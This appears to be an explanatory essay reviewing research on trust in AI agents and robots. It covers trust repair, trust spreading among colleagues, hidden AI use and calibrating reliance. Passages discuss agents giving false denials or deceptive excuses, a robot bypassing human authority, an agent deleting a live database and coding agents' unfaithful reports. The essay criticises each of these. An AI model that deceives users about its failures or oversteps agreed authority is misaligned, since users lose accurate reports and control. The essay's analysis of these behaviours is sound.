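An agent can respond to the same failure with an apology, an explanation or a promise, and these are not equally useful. If an agent misreads the dates in a staff file and only apologises, the analyst learns nothing about the other figures. If it explains that it mistook the month for the day, the analyst knows which figures to recheck. That is useful even if the analyst trusts the agent no more than before. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) defines a promise as a statement of intent to correct future behaviour. A promise is useful only if something will make the agent keep it.

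These responses also overlap. The trust researchers Lewicki and Brinsfield, cited by Nagy, list six parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, a promise not to repeat the offence, an offer to repair the damage and a request for forgiveness. An "apology" may be two words long in one experiment and include an explanation, a promise and an offer of compensation in another. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) reports no clear pattern in the results for autonomous systems or in how researchers designed their tests, and attributes this to the lack of a coherent theory.

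### How much words help

Experiments suggest that what a robot says after a failure helps a little to restore trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis in which Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants. They compared each repair strategy with no attempt at repair, which matters because trust can recover without any words once a robot starts doing well. Repair attempts had a significant effect, and apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

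Words may help even less after repeated failures. A University of Michigan press release, *Robot*, describes another experiment by the same two researchers, in which 240 people did a task with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. The robot responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

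Trust often shouldn't recover fully, though. Suppose a user starts with a = 8 and b = 2 in the Beta model, which puts trust at 0.80, and gives successes and failures equal weight. If the robot then fails at three jobs out of ten, trust falls to 15 / (15 + 5), or 0.75. That drop is fair, because the robot did worse than the user expected. Lower trust becomes harmful if the robot then improves and nobody notices. Esterwood warns that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may never get the chance to show it, and Robert adds that people may start working around it.

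Two newer experiments with AI assistants are somewhat more encouraging. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with guidance from a chat assistant that used a large language model. People trusted the assistant significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it did nothing to repair trust. Telling them early tended to work better than telling them late. A builder who hears about a mistake early also has fewer bricks to take off.

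In an online experiment described by TU Dortmund, 261 people used conversational AI agents during a simulated failure. Human-like responses and technical explanations restored people's stated trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people kept using the agent after a technical explanation. Questionnaires alone would not have shown this difference. An explanation may help people decide what they can still safely use the agent for, even if it doesn't change their opinion of it.

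### A claim that the AI has been updated

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested announcing a new model as a response to failure, an option people don't have. They asked 300 people to judge a simulated AI's answers, half of them on shapes and half on animals. Some items were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat. Others were obscure animals, such as the markhor, or invented shapes, such as the "pyrangle". Nobody told participants whether the AI was right, so they could reliably catch its mistakes only on familiar items.

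The AI got eight of the first ten items right, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Before the last ten, it apologised, denied being at fault, promised to do better, said its model had been updated, or gave no message. Participants rated their trust from one to seven after each set of ten. Average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals after the second ten.

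The published comparisons imply the following differences in final trust between each group and the group that saw no message, adjusted for people's earlier trust in the AI.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |

Pareek and colleagues found that announcing an update repaired trust significantly better than a denial, a promise or silence. They reported a significant advantage for an apology only over a denial. Some participants doubted that an AI could make promises.

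In every group, the AI was exactly as accurate at the end as at the start. Without a message, trust recovered only partly, and one participant said the AI had to "re-earn my trust". Trust rose above its original level when a message told people the AI had been updated. The message was only text, followed by a six-second delay to make the update seem real. People had some reason to believe the message because they had seen the AI improve on familiar items, but they had no reason to trust the AI more than they had at first.

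A notice saying "we have updated the model" could be an honest way for an agent's maker to repair trust, since updates often fix problems. But it may raise trust just as much when the update has nothing to do with the user's problem. A more useful notice would name the kind of error the update is meant to prevent and give the results of a test for it.

### Which apology people prefer

The wording of an apology matters more for some errors than for others. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot making a mistake. The chatbot gets the time of a booking wrong, invents a research reference, or suggests nursing and teaching as careers, apparently because Alice is a woman.

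Participants chose between pairs of apologies. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added a cause, such as not accounting for the time zone. An empathic one mentioned the effect on Alice, such as confusion or wasted time. The same correct answer or better suggestion followed every apology.

People generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented reference. Some explanations were more useful than others. Alice can learn from the time zone explanation what to watch for when she next makes a booking. The explanation for the invented reference was that the chatbot generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, which applies to almost everything it writes.

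People were also more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the booking error than after the biased advice or the invented reference. Their ratings of how angry they would be and whether they would stop using the chatbot did not differ significantly by type of mistake. The study compared apologies only with each other, and always with the problem solved, so it shows which wording people like rather than how much trust an apology restores.

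### Compensation

In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025), participants in an online game worked with a robot that repeatedly performed badly or behaved immorally. The robot then sent a message of apology, denial, explanation or compensation, or stayed silent. Compensation worked best: it increased trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again, and made them less uncomfortable with it.

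In one experiment, a robot's moral violations damaged people's trust in its morals and their willingness to work with it again more than its poor performance did. In Nagy's thesis on the experiment, however, the two kinds of failure did not differ in their effect on trust in the robot's performance. If people think less of a robot's skill after it cheats them, they may also give an agent less credit for good work after it gives a false report.

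Other research is less favourable to compensation. Ashktorab and colleagues cite work in which compensation alone gave people more immediate satisfaction, but an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation created more trust and made them more willing to return. This is plausible for agents too, since a customer who gets a refund for a deleted database still needs to know whether the next one is safe.

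### Denials and outside causes

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study did not know at first whether the accusation of dishonesty against the accountant was true. When later evidence showed that the accountant was guilty, an earlier apology had been the better choice, and a denial was better only when the evidence showed that the accountant was innocent. The results therefore don't support denying every accusation of dishonesty. A false denial is especially risky for an agent that has deleted a file, because the system's records may show what it did.

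It is wrong for an agent to falsely deny a mistake even if nobody finds out, because a user who believes the denial will keep relying on the agent for the task it gets wrong and won't look for other damage. But if the agent was not at fault, for example because a network fault corrupted a file, it should say so and point to the log. Otherwise the user may correct the wrong problem.

The advantage of denial hasn't carried over well to machines. Denial did worst in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, where the AI's errors were obvious. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a study of people working with robots, denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did, whether the failure was one of integrity or competence.

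Blaming an outside cause is a milder way to shift responsibility, and one recent paper suggests that it works. *Apologizing artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two experiments in which people received advice from an AI or a human expert on either an objective task, estimating weight, or a subjective one, scoring attractiveness. The adviser gave accurate estimates at first, then made an obvious error. It then did nothing, apologized, or apologized and gave a reason. The reason was either a limit of the tool itself, such as not yet supporting some features of the image, or an external cause, such as people having given the AI too few similar images.

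According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, people's reliance fell further when an AI made an error and apologised than when a human expert did. The weight of advice dropped by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human, but the loss of confidence in the advice did not differ significantly. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. On the objective task, blaming an outside cause restored more reliance than admitting a limit of the tool, and it worked better for the AI than for the human. The summary omits the number of participants and the amount of reliance restored, so it is hard to judge how much blaming an outside cause helped.

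The summary suggests that people see an AI's competence as fixed. If so, an AI that admits a limit leads them to expect the same error again, while one that blames an outside cause makes the error look like an accident. But the two reasons given in these experiments were very similar. An AI that has not learned from similar images will probably fail on the next one, so the "external" cause is also a lasting weakness of the tool.

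If the outside cause is real, naming it can help users calibrate their trust, because they can be careful with unusual images and keep relying on the AI for ordinary ones. If it isn't, the excuse restores reliance on a tool that is still faulty. OwnYourAI's summary says that a deceitful apology might be acceptable in some cases, such as a navigation aid that needs to keep its users calm. This is a poor example, because people urgently need to know when the navigation aid they are following is faulty. An instruction such as "stop here while I check the route" could keep them calm without misleading them.

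Other evidence favours accepting blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 people, participants thought agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. Ashktorab and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Song that may explain the conflicting results. Human-like agents in that experiment restored more trust when they blamed themselves, while machine-like agents did better when they blamed outside causes. A coding agent that chats like a colleague but runs commands like a program could fall into either group, so its maker has little reason to expect an excuse to restore more trust than an honest account of the failure.

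### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

Some people won't apologize because admitting a fault may be embarrassing or put their job at risk, so an apology can be useful evidence that a person is more likely to change. Ashktorab and colleagues point out that chatbots don't have the difficulty apologizing that people often do.

Suppose a colleague apologises nine times in ten when they are going to change their behaviour, and three times in ten when they aren't. Under Bayes' rule, an apology triples the odds that they will change. If an agent apologises after every complaint, whether or not it will behave differently, the apology doesn't change the odds that it will. The apology may still be polite, and it may confirm that the agent has registered the complaint.

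The philosopher Nick Smith lists 12 features of a full apology, which Ashktorab and colleagues summarise. An agent can supply several of them, such as an accurate account of what happened and recognition of the harm. Sincere intentions, suitable emotions and a commitment to reform are harder to supply. The apology should also come from someone with the standing to accept blame. When participants in the same study explained how responsible chatbots are for their actions, about 31 per cent attributed control to the people behind the chatbots.

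The commitment to reform matters most in practice. When an agent writes "I will always ask before deleting files," the underlying model does not change. The sentence may influence the agent while it remains in the conversation, but a new session may start without it. The user can make the promise last longer by saving it as a standing instruction, though agents can break those too, as many developers have found. Removing the agent's ability to delete files is a more durable safeguard.

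An explanation is better evidence than an apology, but only if it is true. The agent's explanation of its failure may be as unsupported as the report that caused the problem. Users can easily test some explanations. For example, if an agent says it misread dates because of their format, the user can give it the same file with the dates written out in full and see whether the error disappears.

### Repair by deed

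Deeds can give users something to check, though each deed solves only part of the problem:

- **Reversing the damage** reduces the loss. If an agent restores a deleted folder, the user can open it and see whether everything is there. This doesn't show that the agent won't delete another one, and some actions, such as sending an email to a client, can't be undone.
- **Showing the fix** gives evidence about the future if it deals with the cause. An agent that corrects one wrong total has fixed one number. If it also shows the faulty formula and corrects it everywhere, the user has reason to expect fewer such errors. A test that the user chooses is better evidence than one the agent chooses, since the agent might pick one that it already passes.
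- **Accepting narrower permissions** limits what the next failure can do. An agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, however poor its judgement is, so the user doesn't have to believe any promise. The cost is that the agent can no longer do some useful work, or must stop and ask more often.

There is little direct evidence on how these actions affect trust in AI agents. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research in which people thought a robot was more capable if it offered a plan to fix the error as well as an apology. Compensation succeeded in the experiment by Nagy and colleagues, which also fits the idea that people want more than an expression of regret.

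Jason Lemkin went back to Replit's agent after the company promised him a refund and a separation between test and live databases. The refund was for the loss he had already suffered, and the separation was meant to prevent another. We can't tell from one case whether he returned because of the refund, the separation or simply the tool's usefulness.

### A robot that gives up authority

*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis, tested whether an agent can repair trust by giving up some of its power. Thirty people each led a simulated search-and-rescue mission with two robots. RescueBot searched 14 buildings for injured people on its own initiative, while HelperBot followed the participant and took orders. Some jobs, such as carrying a badly injured person, needed two team members, so control of HelperBot mattered.

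For the first few minutes, RescueBot asked the participant before using HelperBot. Then it ordered HelperBot to help with an obstacle or a victim without asking the participant or giving them a chance to intervene. The action still served the mission, but it violated the agreement about who was in charge. Kroon designed this as a failure of integrity.

RescueBot then promised all participants that it would do better. For one group, it also lowered its own autonomy and offered to let participants restrict its work with HelperBot. It now recommended removing the fallen tree and waited for a decision, whereas before it had announced "I will remove the fallen tree". Participants rated their trust before the violation, after it and after the attempted repair. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

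This is weak evidence that giving up authority doesn't help. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly one standard deviation. Both groups received the promise, so the comparison can't show whether the promise helped. Lower autonomy may also have had two opposite effects, because it gave participants back their control but gave them more decisions to make during a rescue. Participants' comments showed that the team didn't communicate as they expected, which may have mattered more to them than who had authority over HelperBot.

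A trust questionnaire may also be the wrong way to test such a repair, because once RescueBot has to ask, the participant can work with it safely without trusting it more than before.

### Enough trust for the job

Webb and Hunt (2026) argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that a team should keep trust "good enough" for the task at hand, rather than always trying to restore it to its earlier level. They call this "satisficing" trust, from a term for settling on an adequate option instead of searching for the best one.

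Different situations require different amounts of trust. A firefighter may trust a robot enough to let it map an empty building, but not enough to let it choose between continuing its search and helping a civilian. The second job requires more trust, even though nothing has gone wrong and the firefighter trusts the robot as much as before. When there isn't enough trust, the team can try to increase it through an apology, an explanation or a run of good work. It can also reduce the amount of trust it needs by giving a person more control.

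Webb and Hunt prefer to set rules before a mission for how much autonomy a robot has. A slow rover in an empty building might have full autonomy, while an unreliable drone near civilians would have to hand control back to a person. They think some morally difficult decisions will always require more trust than a robot can or should earn, so a person must make them. They also note that research comparing apologies, denials, explanations and promises has not shown that any one of them works best, so a team takes a risk if it relies on repair alone.

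If an AI agent works on a copy of a database instead of the live one, a missed error does less damage, so the agent doesn't need to be as reliable for the user to reasonably skip checks. Moving the agent to a copy may therefore let the user stop checking every step, even though it doesn't make the agent more reliable or change anyone's opinion of it.

Webb and Hunt also want robots to monitor people's trust during a mission. A robot might detect that a teammate was delegating less, overriding it more often or sounding frustrated, and then try to repair the trust. There is still little evidence that such signals reliably indicate trust. In the gas-leak exercise by Milivojevic and colleagues, changes in trust were correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most, but a person's movements may differ from a robot's for many reasons unrelated to trust.

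Automatic repair would also be dangerous if people were right to lose trust. A better apology wouldn't help a teammate who has started overriding a robot because its sensor is failing. Webb and Hunt allow for this by including actions that lower trust, such as warning people when a task may be beyond the robot's abilities. The system needs information about both how reliable the robot is and how much people trust it to determine whether to reassure the teammate or hand over the controls.

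## How trust in an agent spreads among colleagues

Suppose three analysts share an AI agent. One has used it daily for months, another tried it once, and the third has only heard the other two talk about it. All three have an opinion of the agent, so the team's trust depends on more than each analyst's own experience. After hearing about one analyst's bad morning with the agent, the other two can lose trust in it too. Each analyst may also count on the other two to check the agent's reports, so all three may approve one that nobody has read properly.

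The National Academies expected reputation and gossip to matter more as AI systems became more autonomous, but their model of trust covered only two parties. Most other research on trust in machines has also studied one person with one system.

### Trust at second hand

In *TIP* (2023), Guo, Yang and Shi extended the Beta model's running totals of good experience (a) and bad experience (b) to cover what people hear from others. People compare their own trust in a machine with a colleague's. If the colleague trusts it more, the difference adds to a. If the colleague trusts it less, it adds to b:

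addition to b = w × trust in the colleague × (own trust − colleague's trust)

Here w is the weight a person gives to second-hand bad news. Suppose an analyst has a = 8, b = 2 and w = 5, so their trust in the agent is 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.80. A colleague then reports their own trust in the agent as 0.50.

| Analyst's trust in the colleague | Added to b | Analyst's new trust in the agent |
|---|---|---|
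| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model on 15 pairs of people who looked for threats with two drones, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone and then told their partner how much they trusted it. The model matched people's ratings with a typical error of 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of the model without second-hand experience had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the fuller model has two more adjustable numbers per person and the researchers tested it on the ratings they had used to fit it.

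The formula also implies that trust could change without new evidence. If the colleague repeats the same opinion the next day, the analyst's trust falls again, from 0.70 to 0.65. In the experiment, each new score followed more work with a drone, but in an office people may hear about the same failure several times. If they treat each retelling as new evidence, they can lose as much trust over one error as they would over several.

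Other research also suggests that a colleague's trust in an AI carries more weight when the colleague seems trustworthy. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment and a second study in which people had money at stake. In both, a human teammate's trust in an AI teammate strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it. The link disappeared when participants thought the human teammate was less trustworthy.

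In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (2025), Duan, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams of humans and AI. They asked how people reacted when a human or AI teammate expressed trust or distrust in an AI teammate. Both trust and distrust spread more readily when the teammate expressing them seemed trustworthy. The findings rely on people's own accounts of being influenced, so they don't measure the size of the effect.

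A trustworthy colleague who reads only an agent's summaries may miss most of its failures and sincerely recommend it. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent would learn more by asking how the colleague checked its work than by asking how much they trust it. Similarly, an AI that recommends another AI running on the same model may overlook the errors the other tends to make.

### Why distrust spreads more easily

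In a later laboratory experiment, *"If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To"*, Duan and colleagues (2026) linked pairs of teams, each with two people and one AI. The teams flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of an AI spread more easily than trust, both within teams and between them. Within a team, people's views of the AI came from working with it directly, but word of mouth mattered more between teams, especially when it was negative.

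Participants also favoured their own team when deciding whom to trust, which should have made them discount warnings from the other team. They may have listened anyway because, as the remark in the title suggests, people who work with an AI every day and still distrust it probably know of a problem with it. The experiment had 40 participants in only ten linked pairs of teams, so its results need repeating.

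Distrust could also spread more easily than trust because failures make better stories. Suppose an agent is right 90 times in 100, and its user tells a colleague about all ten failures but only one in ten of the successes. The colleague hears about nine successes and ten failures. A colleague who takes these stories as a fair sample will think the agent is right less than half the time.

Teams have reason to take bad news about an agent seriously. If most of its false reports go unnoticed, a warning from the one person who caught one may correct everyone else's misplaced trust. Whether the spread of distrust improves a team's calibration depends on how much members trusted the agent before and how many of its failures they had missed.

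### Trust in colleagues who use AI

People also judge their colleagues for using AI. In six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly*, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker examined how an employee's use of AI affects a supervisor's trust. Five were economic games in which people could win or lose real money by trusting someone, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) on the Israeli science site Hayadan. The first two studies had 392 and 601 participants. In the sixth, a field study, academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students.

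In one experiment, supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI, but did not judge the quality of the work itself. They trusted the employee 68 per cent of the time when the employee had worked without AI and 24 per cent of the time when the employee had used it, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*

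The two accounts differ on whether an employer can prevent this. Blizovsky reports that the penalty remained when the employer allowed AI, and stopped being statistically significant only when the employer explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann writes that employees lose trust even at workplaces that encourage AI. Encouragement may have reduced the penalty without removing it, since a smaller effect can fail to reach statistical significance.

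Norkin and Kirchner point out in *Interpersonal Trust Development in GenAI-augmented Organisations* that generative AI makes the quality and reliability of work more uncertain, so supervisors have some reason to be cautious about work done with AI. But a supervisor who distrusts every employee who uses AI fails to distinguish those who check every figure from those who forward the output unread.

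Other studies have found similar penalties. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell each time someone disclosed using AI, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. In a study of staff described in Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI*, 40 per cent of respondents thought managers were sincere when AI had done much of the work on an email, compared with 83 per cent when it had done little. Respondents were more forgiving of their own use of AI.

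Managers don't necessarily distrust AI itself. In a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, reported in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026), a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of employees. The survey involved different people and a different question from the experiments, but a manager could trust AI and still think less of an employee who uses it, for example by seeing its use as a sign of low effort.

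### Why workers might hide their use of AI

A penalty this large gives workers a reason to say nothing. Suppose a worker has used an agent and cares only about whether the supervisor trusts this one report. If the worker admits it, the chance is 24 per cent. If the worker hides it, the chance is 68 per cent, unless the supervisor finds out, in which case assume it falls to zero. With p as the chance of being found out, hiding pays when

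0.68 × (1 − p) > 0.24

This is true whenever p is below about 65 per cent. A worker who thinks further ahead has more reason to be open, because being caught in a deception could damage trust for a long time. But someone who expects never to be caught may not give that risk much weight.

Meyers and his colleagues worry that the tension will lead to such hidden use, which Tangermann calls "shadow AI". Schilke (2026) notes that many people already use AI without revealing it. *Your Biggest AI Innovators Might Be Breaking the Rules* (2026) reports an American Management Association survey of 1,365 professionals, which found that employees' use of unapproved AI tools was growing rapidly. This is weaker evidence of hidden use, because people may use unapproved tools openly. None of these findings shows how much the trust penalty itself leads people to hide their AI use.

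Hidden use would also distort what a team learns about its agents. If an analyst passes off an agent's report as their own, colleagues will attribute its successes and errors to the analyst. The analyst can't warn others about a false report without revealing where it came from. A reviewer who thinks a person wrote the report may also not look for mistakes that people rarely make, such as describing a test that was never run.

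### Working with an agent in place of a colleague

Agents also change how people divide up work and talk about it. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work online with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each pair had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace, where both partners could chat, write text and choose or generate images. The researchers told participants only afterwards what kind of partner they had, but 94.5 per cent of those with an agent recognised it as an AI.

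| Measure | People with an agent, compared with people in human pairs |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 24% higher |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of the text written by the partner | 58%, against 50% |
| Advertisements submitted per person | 50% more |
| Quality of the text, rated from 1 to 7 | 0.32 higher |
| Quality of the images, rated from 1 to 7 | 0.14 lower |

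Two people working together still submitted more advertisements in total than one person with an agent. The advertisements made with agents were also more alike. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

People in human pairs sent a larger share of social and emotional messages, such as apologies for a delay, than people paired with an agent. In human pairs, people who sent more of these messages also submitted more advertisements, perhaps because the messages helped them coordinate. Among people working with an agent, those who sent more of them produced fewer and worse advertisements. These are correlations, so they don't show that being friendly to an agent lowers output.

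Ju and Aral measured delegation, by how much of the text each partner wrote, but did not measure trust. People may leave the writing to an agent because they trust it or because they have lost interest. Those who delegated more submitted fewer advertisements, and Ju and Aral suggest that they may have been less engaged. They also suggest that people might have trusted the agent less with images than with text, but they did not ask the participants.

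When people praised an agent partner's work, the agent's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. Praise had no significant effect in human pairs. This is the closest thing to evidence about trust. It would fit people discovering what the agent did well and relying on it more, although the agent may simply have been doing good work at the time.

In the experiment, both people in a human pair had to confirm each advertisement before submitting it, while a person working with an agent decided alone. This may account for some of the extra speed of the pairs with an agent. Replacing a colleague with an agent also removed a human check, and the study did not test how many errors that check would have caught.

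### When each reviewer relies on the others

Adding a second or third reviewer gives less protection than it seems to if everyone then checks less carefully. Suppose a careful check would catch an error in an agent's report 80 per cent of the time, but three colleagues each skim the report because two others will see it. Each skim has a 40 per cent chance of catching the error.

If the three checks are independent, one person's chance of missing the error doesn't depend on whether the others miss it. The chance that all three miss it is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so the team catches the error about 78 per cent of the time, almost as often as one careful check would.

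In practice, their checks probably aren't independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose half of all errors are obvious, such as a total that doesn't add up, and skimming catches 70 per cent of them. The other half are buried in the data, and skimming catches only 10 per cent of those. Each person still catches 40 per cent of errors on average, but the team now catches 97 per cent of the obvious errors and 27 per cent of the buried ones, or 62 per cent overall.

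At worst, all three read the same summary, look at the same total and catch or miss the same errors, so the second and third checks add nothing.

| Who checks the report | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|
| One person, carefully | 80% |
| Three people skimming, independently | 78% |
| Three people skimming, when half the errors are hard for everyone to see | 62% |
| Three people skimming, who all catch or miss the same errors | 40% |
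| Three people checking carefully and independently | 99% |

Skimming can still seem sensible to each of them. If an agent is right 95 per cent of the time and a missed error wastes an hour, a careful two-minute check saves someone working alone 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If two colleagues are also skimming the report independently, together they will miss only 36 per cent of errors, and the careful check saves less than a minute, so it is no longer worth doing. But if all three expect the others to look and nobody does, a careful check would again save 2.4 minutes, and none of them would know that it was needed.

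People may also check less than the team needs because their colleagues share the consequences of an error. If an error wastes an hour and three colleagues split the loss equally, each has only a third as much reason to prevent it as someone who would lose the whole hour. Ju and Aral cite the economist Bengt Holmström's related point that individual contributions to a team's work are hard to observe. For example, colleagues may not be able to tell from an approval whether the reviewer read a report carefully or skimmed it.

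There is little direct evidence on how often colleagues rely on each other in this way when they review an agent's work, but several approvals can mislead the next reader. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in about 37 per cent of the coding agents' reports they sampled. Suppose three people have skimmed such a report and found nothing wrong. The chance that it contains an unfaithful claim falls to about 11 per cent if their checks were independent, but only to 26 per cent if they all looked at the same things. A fourth colleague who sees only the three approvals can't tell which figure applies.

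## Ways to bring reliance closer to reliability

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* argues that the aim is appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. People should accept more of an agent's correct work and less of its incorrect work. Telling them to trust agents less may only lead them to reject more of both.

### Statements of uncertainty

One simple method is for an agent to state how sure it is. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested this on 64 civilians and 65 military personnel, who watched videos of two house searches guided by drones. One drone gave only advice, such as that the way ahead was clear. The other also gave its level of certainty, such as 70 per cent. Halfway through each search, the drone failed to warn of a thief or a bomb.

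Civilians trusted the two drones about equally before the error. Just after it, they trusted the drone that gave percentages more than the other, by 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Their trust then rose by 0.80 points after an apology with an explanation, compared with 0.34 points without the apology. Military participants trusted the drone with percentages slightly more overall, but neither the percentages nor the apology significantly affected how their trust changed after the error. Some of them said that soldiers admit mistakes but rarely say "I am sorry".

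The study measured trust but not reliance, because participants made no decisions. Higher trust after an error also isn't always an improvement. If a drone reports 70 per cent confidence and that figure is accurate, it should be wrong three times in ten, so one error is little reason to trust it less. But participants couldn't have distinguished this drone from one that reported the same confidence and was wrong half the time.

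Language models often have useful information about their own uncertainty that their answers don't convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from three older models were right. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

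People were better at judging whether the model's answers were correct when phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal probability. The researchers simulated this match by selecting cases in which the wording already fit the probability. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They seldom knew enough to improve on the model, and when they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. A statement of doubt is therefore most useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert. Neither study tested an agent on a long task, where a single confidence figure would have to cover errors at every step.

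### Adapting to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tried to counteract the effects of high and low trust. They recruited doctors to make diagnoses and graduates to answer school science questions. Both groups rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each problem.

People who rated their trust in the AI higher after one problem switched to its answer more often when they disagreed with it on the next (correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 across three groups). Higher trust went with more over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78) and less under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations compare averages at each level of trust, so they overstate how well a rating predicts any single decision.

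If the trust rating was 4 or lower, the AI then added a few sentences supporting its answer. If the rating was 9 or 10, it gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Compared with an AI that never adapted to the ratings, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at moments of low trust by 13 to 31 per cent and improved final decisions by 10 to 19 per cent. The counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust by 10 to 23 per cent and improved decisions by 8 to 20 per cent.

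Explanations worked less well when the AI showed them every time. In the medical task, always showing doctors supporting explanations made their decisions worse, perhaps because they saw plausible arguments for wrong diagnoses more often.

Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used a small language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group.

| Moment | Measure | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
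|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Right answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust | Wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high trust | Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is some of the best evidence that an intervention can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it relied on people reporting their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of answers, their best estimate correlated only 0.51 with people's ratings, and no method detected very high or very low trust well. People also learned the right answer each time, which seldom happens when an agent hands over a finished notebook.

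The method also treats high trust as a problem even if the AI deserves it. Someone who gives a trust rating of 9 to a system that is right 95 per cent of the time may not need a list of doubts. A system that tracks people's trust could also use that information to manipulate them, so Srinivasan and Thomason want developers to tell users about the tracking.

### Forced reflection

A forced pause gives people time to think but no new information. In the same research, participants with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could accept it. This reduced over-reliance and improved their decisions on the science questions. When trust was low, the researchers tried showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking. This did not help, and the message was false because the AI did no extra reasoning.

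A ten-second pause adds little time to one decision, but over 100 approvals the pauses would add almost 17 minutes. They also don't help novices who can't judge the work.

For agents, forced reflection is still mostly a proposal. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend placing friction at strategic points in an agent's work rather than at every step. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them practice at the skills they delegate.

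### Second opinions

Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence that their answer is right the more often they fail on the same jobs. Suppose each agent gets 90 jobs in 100 right, and they always give the same wrong answer when both fail. If their failures are independent, they agree on 82 jobs on average and are right on 81 of those. If they fail on the same 10 jobs, they agree on all 100 and are right on 90, so comparing their answers reveals none of the errors.

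| Jobs on which both agents fail | Jobs on which they agree | Share of agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent faults) | 82 | 99% |
| 5 (half their faults shared) | 90 | 94% |
| 10 (identical faults) | 100 | 90% |

Agents with identical faults agree on every job, so comparing their answers gives the user the most reassurance but catches none of their errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on AI in public services, acknowledges that its own results have this problem, because agreement among versions of one model family isn't independent evidence.

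Different systems can find different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93, including 22 of the 29 that the best one missed.

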